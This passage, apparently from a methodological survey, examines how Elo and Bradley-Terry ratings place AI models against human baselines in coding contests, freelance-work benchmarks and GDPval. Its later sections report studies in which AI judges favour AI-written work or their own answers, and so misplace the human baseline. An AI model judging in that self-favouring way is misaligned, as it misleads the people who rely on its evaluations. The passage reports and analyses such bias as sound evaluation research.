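Division 1 contests are the hardest and Division 4 the easiest. Quan and colleagues left out Division 1 because most of their models did poorly on even its easiest problems. Their best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached a rating of 1,578. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings of 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for o3, which puts o3 ahead of 99.8% of contestants.

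*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rates an AI model by which problems it solves, not by its place in a contest. Codeforces gives a problem the rating d if a contestant rated d has a 50% chance of solving it. The benchmark takes these difficulties from human results as fixed and estimates the AI's rating with the Rasch model on the Elo scale. A bell-shaped prior on that rating keeps it finite even if the AI solves every problem. The method ignores speed, so an AI and a person with equal ratings may finish in very different places in a real contest.

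### Attempts, penalties and sampling

Selecting among many attempts can substantially raise a model's score. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further on programming, had a rating of 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed the sample tests shown with each problem raised it to 2,092, and a fuller selection strategy raised it to 2,214. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem, the same system scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. OpenAI's paper reports that with 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal cutoff.

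Some procedures also favor models on time penalties. Quan and colleagues allowed eight attempts per problem and assumed that every solution arrived in the first minute, so the models lost no points for time. A model would place ahead of someone who solved the same problems with the same number of failed attempts but took an hour. In the four-person example, moving from third to second would add 258 points.

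Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured several of these effects by testing five models on problems from 2025. An evaluator who generates several solutions at once must choose the order in which to count them. A model avoids every penalty for failure if a correct solution is counted first, but receives all of them if it is counted last. In one contest, this choice changed the rating of Alibaba's Qwen3 by 394 points. For DeepSeek V3.1, the average effect was 17 points with three solutions and 70 with nine. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) avoids choosing an order by using each model's expected penalty.

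Repeating the whole test changes the ratings too. Zheng and colleagues ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average ratings in the three runs were 1,832, 1,503 and 1,483, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating changed by 1,348 points.

A model's rating from a single contest is unreliable. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a model that performed above 2,600 in one contest and below 1,000 in another. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the standard deviation of the overall rating to about 50 points.

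A model's average rating across contests still depends on which kinds of contest the evaluator chooses. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 averaged 2,388.5 in Division 1 and 1,500.5 in Division 4, where MiniMax-M2 also averaged exactly 1,500.5. The identical figures suggest a ceiling, since under their rating equation, which is the same as CodeElo's, even the best possible place in a weak field gives only a modest rating. A strong model's average would then fall as the evaluator added more easy contests.

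Differences like these may explain why reports disagree about the same model. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for DeepSeek-R1, and a later report gave 1,530 for the same version, according to Zheng and colleagues. For their own ratings, they checked solutions with tests written by language models, which may accept some programs that Codeforces would reject.

### Why a puzzle rating is not a playing rating

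Chess puzzles are another kind of shared problem. A puzzle gets its rating from the people who try it, with each attempt treated as a game between the solver and the puzzle. These ratings form a separate pool with its own zero. *ChessQA* (2025) likewise separates leaderboards that measure accuracy on single positions from those that estimate Elo through full games against engines.

Puzzles and games also test different abilities. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is a strong move to find, while a player in a game isn't told which moments are important and has to avoid serious mistakes for dozens of moves. Kolasani and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium effort, blundered on 4.2% of its moves. If blunders were independent, it would make at least one in 82% of 40-move games.

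People with both puzzle and game ratings could provide a conversion between the two, but it might not hold for programs. In the DeepMind tournament described earlier, two networks solved almost the same share of puzzles but finished 267 points apart in games.

### When people and AI find different things hard

The order of tasks from easy to hard can differ between people and models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that language models could solve extremely difficult college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

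Programming contests give similar, though less certain, evidence. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 but only 948 in Division 4, where the problems are easier for people. Other models scored over 500 points higher in the same Division 4 contests, so a ceiling can't explain the gap. But Zheng and colleagues used only two contests per division, so chance may account for part of it.

Success rates also vary by problem type. In Quan and colleagues' tests, o1-mini solved 35% of sorting problems and 31% of mathematics problems on a single attempt, but less than 5% of problems about trees, a way of organizing data in branches. Tree problems may also be harder for people, so these rates alone do not show that the order of difficulty differs between o1-mini and people. A better test would compare the model's success rates across types on problems with the same human rating.

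The bias depends on which problems the evaluator includes. Suppose a model's average strength is 1,800, but one type of problem is 300 points easier for it than for people and another type is 300 points harder. If all the problems are rated 1,800, the model would solve 85% of the first type and 15% of the second. An even mix gives it a rating of 1,800. If four fifths of the problems are of the easier type, it solves 71% of them overall and its rating rises to 1,955. If four fifths are of the harder type, its rating falls to 1,645.

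An even mix does not fully fix this. If all the problems are rated 1,400, the model solves about 81%, which implies a rating of 1,653. If they are all rated 2,200, it solves about 19%, which implies 1,947. The same model seems almost 300 points stronger on the hard set. As problems get harder for humans, its success rate falls more slowly than the Elo formula predicts, because a problem's difficulty for humans only roughly predicts its difficulty for this model.

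Rating the model separately by problem type and by difficulty would reveal both effects. For engines, the equivalent check is to calculate a separate rating from the games against each opponent. But like the item-bias tests used in education, neither check can detect an advantage that is the same on every problem or against every engine.

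## Human work entered in comparisons between AI systems

Evaluators can also collect bridge comparisons directly, by mixing people's finished work with the models' work and asking judges which they prefer. They usually treat all the human work as one contestant, the *human baseline*, and give it a reference rating of 1,000.

### How the Remote Labor Index rates people and agents

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations and data analyses. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave the briefs and files to AI agents, which are models that can use a computer to carry out a task. Trained evaluators then judged the results.

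The evaluators made two kinds of judgment. In the first, they compared an agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. An agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which its work meets this standard. In the second, they compared two agents' work and chose whichever came closer to satisfying the brief, or the better work if both satisfied it. They compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25. The researchers then fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to both kinds of judgment and set the human baseline at 1,000.

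In comparisons with human work, evaluators knew which work was the freelancer's and were instructed to treat it as the standard for success. An agent could therefore leave out anything minor that the freelancer had left out. Evaluators could judge the freelancer's work to be worse than an agent's, but not to have failed the brief.

### Checking the human rating against the automation rates

Readers can check the published ratings against the automation rates, each of which corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240. Manus, the best agent, succeeded on six.

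| Agent | Published rating | Predicted successes | Actual successes | Rating implied by the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 13 | 6 | 364 |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 11 | 5 | 331 |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 10 | 3 | 241 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 9 | 5 | 331 |
| GPT-5, command line | 436 | 9 | 4 | 292 |
| GPT-5, computer use | 431 | 9 | 2 | 170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 8 | 2 | 170 |

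The ratings predict about 69 successes in total, but the agents had 27. Predictions for individual agents normally differ somewhat from their results, because the fit also has to match the comparisons between agents. However, the human baseline was compared only with these seven agents, and a maximum likelihood fit has to reproduce its total score, so its predicted losses should add up to 27 at most. Giving some agents more weight would not explain the gap, because the lowest predicted rate, 3.3% for Gemini, is higher than the highest actual rate, 2.5% for Manus.

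Chance doesn't explain this either, because the ratings and the automation rates come from the same judgments. The most likely cause is something in the fitting procedure, such as a penalty on large ratings. Mazeika and colleagues don't mention such a penalty, and they describe their method as the one Arena uses.

Every agent's rating would have to fall by about 167 points to predict 27 successes with the gaps between agents unchanged. The drop may need to be larger, because the automation rate counts a tie with the human work as a success, while the Bradley-Terry fit counts it as half a win. If every success was a tie, the ratings would have to fall by about 290 points.

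There are also too few successes to estimate any single agent's rating precisely. Six successes in 240 projects give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 5.4%, which corresponds to ratings from about 190 to 500.

Ratings from the two kinds of judgment may also be in different units. If one agent always delivered a video that was almost good enough and another always delivered a corrupt file, evaluators would prefer the first every time, which implies an enormous gap in ratings. But a client would reject both, so their automation rates would be equal. In the actual results, the gap between Manus and Gemini is 98 points by the published ratings and 194 by the automation rates. The automation rates rest on only six successes against two, so the difference between these gaps could easily be chance.

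### How reliable the acceptance judgments are

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded. This is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the answers were "no", and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The comparisons between agents give better evidence. Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of these, against 33% expected by chance, and chose opposite agents only 5.9% of the time.

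The researchers rechecked every success. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. With a sample of 50, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%. An error rate that high would matter little if agents succeeded half the time, but for an agent with an automation rate of 2.5%, it would mean a true automation rate of about 8% and raise the implied rating from 364 to about 580.

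### The results from July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached an automation rate of about 16%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* give 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240 projects.

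The leaderboard lists automation rates but not Elo ratings. The rates alone imply ratings of about 710 for Fable 5, 583 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 530 for GPT-5.5. These ratings are comparable to Manus's implied rating of 364, not to its published 509, because the published ratings came from the joint fit. The estimates are more precise for better agents, with a standard error of about 31 points for Fable 5 and about 72 for Manus.

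Each rating reflects both the model and its setup, so part of the rise from 364 to 710 may come from a better setup. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. By July 2026 Fable 5 had a budget of $150 and up to 24 hours per project, with a powerful graphics chip when needed. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. Human working time is therefore a poor measure of how hard these projects are for AI, and it could not replace direct comparisons as a link between human and AI ratings.

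The same researchers tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted its threshold so that its average automation rate matched the human average of 3.3% on four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. These errors equal about 205 and 163 Elo points. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An AI judge can therefore rank AI systems well but misplace the human baseline, even after calibration on human judgments.

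### GDPval's blind comparisons

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, controls more of the comparison. It has 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model. The expert ranks them with a single overall judgment and can place the model's work above the professional's.

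systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, summarizes the first results on 220 of the tasks. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the professional's on 47–48% of tasks. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort came second, and the older GPT-4o managed about 12%. If the human baseline is 1,000, these rates put Claude at about 985 and GPT-4o at about 654. Both ratings would be lower if ties counted as half a win.

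According to the wiki, two experts graded the same comparison the same way about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time. The grader therefore appears to have been nearly as consistent with experts as they were with each other. But average agreement can't show whether a grader is biased toward AI work, which is the error that would shift the human baseline. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge's errors all went in one direction.

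### GDPval-AA's human rating of 1,000

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis built its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, in which models do the same 220 tasks and AI judges compare the results. At first the ratings included no human reference, and GPT-5 at medium effort was rated 1,000.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version, which it said "re-baselines ELO to human performance at 1000". Claude Fable 5 led with 1,818, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 1,638 and GPT-5.5 with 1,531. Taken literally, these ratings mean that GPT-5.5's work would beat a professional's 95.5% of the time, and Fable 5's 99.1% of the time.

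The company did not explain in the announcement how it estimated the human position. It could have had its AI judges compare professionals' work with models' work, or inferred the position from OpenAI's expert grades. The two methods could give different results, because AI judges and experts may have different preferences. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, objected to the unclear human rating on the day of the announcement.

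Ratings from before and after the change roughly show where the company placed people. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,769 on the old scale and 1,531 on the new one, a drop of 238 points, and Opus 4.8 dropped by 252. Adding the average drop of 245 to the human baseline would put it at about 1,245 on the old scale, where GPT-5 at high effort was rated 1,294. That gap implies GPT-5 should beat the professionals about 57% of the time, but OpenAI's experts had rated it below Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the professionals on at most 48% of tasks. The comparison is approximate because the new version also used different judges and let models work for longer.

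### Checking the 95% win rate

No expert-graded win rate for GPT-5.5 is available to compare with the 95.5%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, from OpenAI's first study, can serve as anchors instead because both have expert grades and ratings on the old GDPval-AA scale. On the generous assumption that GPT-5 did as well with the experts as Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5's rating against the human baseline is about 985. GPT-5.5 was 475 points above GPT-5 on the old scale, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 1,460. But it was also 1,421 points above GPT-4o, and adding that to GPT-4o's rating of 654 puts GPT-5.5 at 2,075.

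The anchors disagree by more than 600 points because the AI judges put them 946 points apart on the old scale, while the experts put them about 331 points apart. If this reflects a difference in unit, one point on the old scale equals about 0.35 of a point on the expert scale.

| How GPT-5.5 is placed | Rating, with people at 1,000 | Predicted wins against the human work |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from GPT-5 | 1,460 | 93% |
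| Offset from GPT-4o | 2,075 | 99.8% |
| Offset and unit from both | about 1,150 | 70% |
| Published in June 2026 | 1,531 | 95.5% |

The bottom row is close to the top one, but the third row would mean a much smaller lead over the professionals. GPT-4o may be a bad anchor. In GDPval-AA a model has to write and run code to produce its files, which an older model may do badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The version of GPT-4o may also differ from the one OpenAI tested. But dropping GPT-4o would leave only GPT-5, and a difference in unit cannot be detected with only one anchor.

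Agreement between judges is another check. If a model wins 95.5% of its comparisons with human work, two independent judges must agree on at least 91% of those comparisons, ignoring ties. (The chance that both choose the model is at least 0.955², or 0.912, and there is a small chance that both choose the human work.) Experts agreed only 71% of the time in OpenAI's study, but the models were weaker then and the choices were closer. If experts compared GPT-5.5's work with the professionals' and still agreed much less than 91% of the time, its rating of 1,531 would not describe their preferences.

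Even if the 95.5% were properly measured, one comparison for each of the 220 tasks would leave a standard error of about 56 rating points. GDPval anticipated the problem and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models as the test continues. The human position would then depend on a chain of comparisons between models, as in the Go and chess ratings.

### How the human baseline disappeared from the scale

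The human reference did not last long. According to systems-analysis.ru, Fable 5's rating had fallen from 1,818 to about 1,756 by July 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it chose comparisons and re-anchored the scale to make ratings more stable as it added models. Version 2.1 then anchored the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, both submissions in every comparison in this version come from models. The top 15 entries on its leaderboard in November 2026 were also all models. Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1,866 can't be compared with the human rating of 1,000 from June, even though the test has the same name and tasks.

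Version 2.1 also changed the unit. It uses a variant of the Bradley-Terry model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes choose the worse submission. If judges choose correctly with probability η, then

P(judge chooses i over j) = η × σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − η) × σ(θⱼ − θᵢ)

If a model wins 80% of its comparisons with another, an ordinary fit puts it 241 points ahead. With η at 0.9, Crowd-BT attributes some of the losses to the judges' mistakes and puts it 338 points ahead. A link from version 2 to version 2.1 would therefore have to rescale the ratings as well as shift them. It would be simpler to enter the professionals' work in version 2.1 as another contestant and have experts grade some of the same pairs.

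### The 2018 dispute over machine translation

Translation researchers argued about human baselines before these tests existed. WMT, an annual translation competition, scores machines against human reference translations, and its organizers have often had judges rate these references as if they came from another system. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft announced that their system had matched people on the competition's 2017 test. They based this on judges' scores for individual sentences, which showed no significant difference between the system and professional translators.

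In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. The judges preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents rather than isolated sentences. Errors such as an inconsistent name or a pronoun with the wrong gender can be noticeable only in context. A human baseline's rating can therefore depend on how much of the work the judges see.

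Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that some of the Chinese source texts had been translated from English, and that translated texts tend to be simpler. When the researchers used only texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's.

The Microsoft study also showed how much the result depends on which human work is used. It included the competition's reference translations and new ones that the team had commissioned. Judges scored the competition's references well below both the new translations and Microsoft's system. The system would have appeared clearly better than people if those references had been the human baseline, but it appeared equal to people when compared with the new translations.

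### Which people the baseline represents

A rating of 1,000 for "human performance" means something different in each test. The Remote Labor Index recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, who had completed an average of 89 jobs on the site. Dividing the projects' average price by their average length gives about $22 an hour. GDPval's professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and worked in the highest-paid digital occupations of large sectors of the US economy. An AI system halfway between these two groups in skill would be above 1,000 on one scale and below it on the other.

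Neither baseline shows what a typical member of its group would produce given the same task without warning. Most of the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index supplied samples of work they had already finished, probably choosing ones they were proud of. The researchers then reduced an initial 550 projects to 240. A second freelancer given one of these briefs might well fail to match the original. If second freelancers succeeded 60% of the time, an agent with an automation rate of 60% would match them, even though its score would make it appear to fall short of people on 40% of projects.

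The choice of tasks also affects the gap between people and AI. The Remote Labor Index left out content writing because AI systems could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for a test of progress on unsolved work, but it lowers the agents' ratings relative to people. Legal work is mostly missing because it risks exposing personal information. Both tests also leave out work that requires talking to the client as it develops, so their ratings cover only tasks that one person can finish from written instructions.

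Combining many people into one contestant also compresses the scale. Suppose professionals' strengths have a standard deviation of 200 points, and a model is 400 points stronger than the average professional. The model should beat an average professional 91% of the time, but its win rate falls more against stronger professionals than it rises against weaker ones. Its overall win rate is therefore about 87%, which implies a lead of only 324 points. Comparisons between models don't have this problem, so a rating point represents a different gap in strength in the two kinds of comparison, even if the judges are perfect.

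Evaluators could measure this effect by commissioning two or more pieces of human work for each task and having judges compare them with each other as well as with the models' work. If the same people worked on several tasks, each person could have a separate rating. Evaluators could then report a model's rating relative to the median professional or the top tenth, and the spread of human ratings would show how much the choice of reference point matters.

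## How the choice of judges changes the scale

Preference ratings depend on the judges as well as the contestants, because a judge decides who wins each comparison, whereas in chess the rules determine the winner. Two pools with different judges can therefore have different scales even if they share every contestant.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judges. Ten speech models and human speakers took part in the same spoken conversations, and judges chose between pairs of unlabeled responses. Human judges ranked the human speakers 5th of 11, with a rating of 1,006. Three AI judges ranked them 9th, 10th and last, with ratings of 983, 973 and 959. The gaps are small partly because every contestant started at 1,000 and the study set K at only 4, so each vote barely changed the ratings.

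Judges can differ in how consistently they apply a standard, which changes the unit of the rating scale. They can also apply different standards, which changes what the ratings measure. A conversion formula can sometimes correct for a difference in unit, but not for a difference in standards, such as when one group of judges favors charm and another favors accuracy.

### How random answers shrink rating gaps

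Suppose a judge gives an informed answer with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use this model for human raters who rush or lose focus. If an informed judge would choose i over j with probability p, the observed win rate is

p′ = q × p + (1 − q)/2

and the Elo formula converts it to

measured gap = 400 × log₁₀(p′ / (1 − p′))

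For a judge who answers at random 20% of the time, q is 0.8. A true gap of 200 points means p is 0.76, so p′ is 0.708 and the measured gap is about 154 points. At 600 points, p is 0.969, p′ is 0.875 and the measured gap is about 339.

| True gap | Measured gap | Factor needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 1.26 |
| 200 | 154 | 1.30 |
| 400 | 272 | 1.47 |
| 600 | 339 | 1.77 |
| 800 | 367 | 2.18 |

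No single conversion factor corrects this scale. Multiplying the measured gaps by 1.30 restores the 200-point gap but gives only 441 points for the 600-point gap. The stronger contestant loses half of the votes decided by coin flip, however good it is, so it can't win more than 90% of all votes, and the measured gap can't exceed 382 points.

The measured distance also depends on which contestants meet. If four contestants are spaced 200 points apart and only neighbors meet, each gap measures about 154 points, and the distance from first to last is about 461. If the first and last meet directly, the measured distance between them is 339. Two pools with equally careless judges could therefore have different units just because the organizers paired contestants differently.

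AI judges often distort the scale in the opposite direction. In Kargi and Salinas' study, all eight AI judges exaggerated the gaps found in human votes. The researchers think the main cause is that the usual method records every win as a full win, whether the judge scored the answers 9 and 8 or 8 and 2. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executive decisions, similarly found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as the judge, overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Yet the judge's scores correlated with human scores better than the human evaluators' scores did with each other. The paper attributes this high correlation to the exaggerated spread, so a high correlation is not evidence that the unit is right.

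### Models that estimate judge quality

Some rating models estimate each judge's reliability along with the contestants' strengths. Crowd-BT does this with η, a judge's chance of choosing correctly. The model is closely related to the coin-flip model, with q = 2η − 1, so a judge who answers at random 20% of the time has an η of 0.9. But η can also fall below 0.5, which means the judge is wrong more often than right, and the model then counts their votes in reverse.

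Other models give each judge a precision, a number that multiplies the strength gap before the formula converts it to a probability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares both approaches. Under a precision model, a judge who shrinks a 200-point gap to 154 also shrinks a 600-point gap to 461, so one conversion factor is enough. Easy comparisons can show which model fits, because at a true gap of 600 points this judge would choose the better contestant 93% of the time and the coin-flipping judge 88%.

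All these models assume that the judges share one true order of merit, and they estimate each judge's reliability from how well their votes fit that order. A lawyer on a panel of laypeople might look unreliable because she consistently prefers different contracts. If every judge favors AI work, their votes agree and they all get high reliability estimates. The models also assume that a judge is equally reliable for every pair of contestants, which is false if the judge's mistakes mostly favor AI.

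The models also don't supply a common unit for separate panels. In a precision model, doubling every judge's precision and halving every contestant's strength leaves all the predictions the same, so two panels with no judges or comparisons in common could each have their own unit. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) reports that Crowd-BT's designers suggested handling sparse data by adding a virtual contestant that wins once and loses once against every real one. These invented results, like other default settings, would set the offset between unconnected pools.

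### AI judges' preference for AI-written work

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) compared six open-weight AI judges with clinical experts on German hospital documents. Replacing the experts with AI judges changed the winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons. The AI judges also saw pairs of human-written and AI-written discharge summaries in both orders. All six switched their votes toward the AI summary more often than toward the human one, with odds ratios from 2.6 to 13.8.

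The odds ratios are weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that this asymmetry reflects a preference for AI text. A judge whose vote switches when the summaries trade places has chosen the same position twice, so a habit of choosing the first summary could produce the same asymmetry. All six judges also agreed less with the experts when the human summary came second, which fits that explanation.

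*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five AI models. Human judges and an AI judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The human judges scored the AI stories significantly higher than the human ones on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11. On six of these, it gave every AI story a perfect 5, so its scores barely distinguished the AI stories from one another.

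*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analyzed more than 94,000 AI judgments comparing human and machine summaries. The AI judges favored the machine summaries more strongly when the two shared fewer phrases.

The best-known experiment is in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Five AI models wrote alternatives to human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models then chose which item to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often people and AI judges chose the item described by GPT-4, with the difference converted to Elo points.

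| Item | Chosen by people | Chosen by AI judges | Shift toward AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 463 points |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 142 points |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 91 points |

The human choices in this comparison come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The shift also varies with the model that wrote the text. For GPT-3.5's text, the shift was 271 points on products, but on films people chose the AI version slightly more often than the AI judges did.

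*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 valid choices from this experiment. In the runs that recorded positions, the typical judge decided about 40% of items by position alone. Showing both orders keeps this habit from favoring either writer, but the choices made by position still pull the results toward 50%, so the AI judges' underlying preference may be stronger than the table shows.

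Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the texts carried no author labels, so the judges may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. This affects whether the result should be called discrimination, but it matters less for linking the ratings, because a preference for the style AI models write in shifts the human baseline as much as a preference for AI authorship would.

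### Why agreement about AI models cannot validate a link

Suppose human judges rate the work of Alder, Birch and Cedar at 1,500, 1,400 and 1,200, and a person's work at 1,450. An AI judge agrees with them in every respect, except that it adds a bonus of b points to any AI work. When two AI models meet, the bonus cancels:

(Rᵢ + b) − (Rⱼ + b) = Rᵢ − Rⱼ

When a model meets the person, the full bonus remains. With b at 150, the win rates are:

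| Comparison | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alder beats Birch | 64% | 64% |
| Birch beats Cedar | 76% | 76% |
| Alder beats the person | 57% | 76% |
| Birch beats the person | 43% | 64% |
| Cedar beats the person | 19% | 36% |

The AI judge gets the order of the models and the gaps between them right, but it moves the person from second place to third. A million more votes between AI models would not reveal the mistake, because b does not appear in any of their probabilities. A similar failure occurred in practice in the Remote Labor Index, where an AI judge ranked agents well but overstated their success.

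Real preferences are less uniform than this. With human product descriptions as the common opponent, human judges in Laurito and colleagues' experiment put GPT-4 about 56 points above GPT-3.5, while AI judges put it about 248 points above. The order was the same, but the offset and the unit changed.

### Models that favor their own output

An AI judge's preference for its own output, unlike a uniform preference for AI work, can change the order of the AI models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

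In Sol's own rankings, its answers beat 89.5% of their competitors. The other judges' rankings imply a figure of about 47%. Sol's preference for its own answers remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it weakened slightly when they revealed the models' names. Physicians have not finished their review, so there is no expert ranking yet to show which judges were more accurate.

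Models may also favor other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts from four families of open-weight models. No model judged its own answers. Judges favored their own family more often than judges from other families did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The average difference of 6.7 points equals about 47 Elo points when two models are closely matched.

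A judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure. Qwen judges supported Qwen answers far more than other answers, while Yi judges showed no such tendency toward Yi, but this difference arose because Qwen's answers were stronger. When Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the two families' biases were almost identical, at 7.6 percentage points each.

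Other studies find less self-preference once they control for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own work 1.09 points above other work, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing a judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for wrong answers from a similarly capable model. According to Żatuchin's review, only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference remain after that comparison.

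*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) controls for answer quality by comparing answers of equal quality, using scores from two AI models to decide which answers are equal. If those models favor the same kinds of answers as the judges under test, the control could hide part of the bias.

Żatuchin found no clear self-preference in Laurito and colleagues' data. Judges chose their own model's text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Their general preference for AI text was far larger, and it is the bigger problem for linking to human ratings because adding judges from other developers does not average it out. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and disclosed this as a competing interest.

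### Length, style and authorship labels

Human judges also respond to features other than quality. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters gave an AI system's diabetes advice an average of 4.37 and clinicians' advice 3.58. But the AI answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, so it is unclear how much of the AI's lead came from better advice and how much from longer answers.

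*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), a study of lawyers' preferences, separated length from authorship more carefully. It showed 75 participants two legal documents meant to be of comparable quality. Participants judged the longer one more correct 34 times and the shorter one 9 times, with 32 ties. Counting ties as half a win, the longer document leads by 120 Elo points.

AI judges may be even more sensitive to length. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with word counts at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

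Labels can have the opposite effect from style. In an experiment from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), physicians rated AI and doctors' answers about equally when they didn't know the source, but marked the AI answers down for accuracy and completeness when the answers were labeled. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that raters had little preference between unlabeled human and AI texts.

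Authorship labels also affect AI judges. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which 556 people and 13 AI models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. Both groups favored passages labeled as human-written, and the effect was larger among the AI models. An AI judge could therefore favor AI writing when it sees only the text and human writing when it sees a label.

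No fixed correction would remove these label effects, because much of the bias in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) varied from one document to another. In that paper, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when its label named a rival model. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators knew which work was the freelancer's, so a label effect could have raised the index's human baseline.

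### Different groups of human judges

Human judges don't share a single scale either. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific. Its 23,404 participants, from the US and UK, talked with two unnamed models at once and then compared them. The study covers 28 models and 22 demographic groups.

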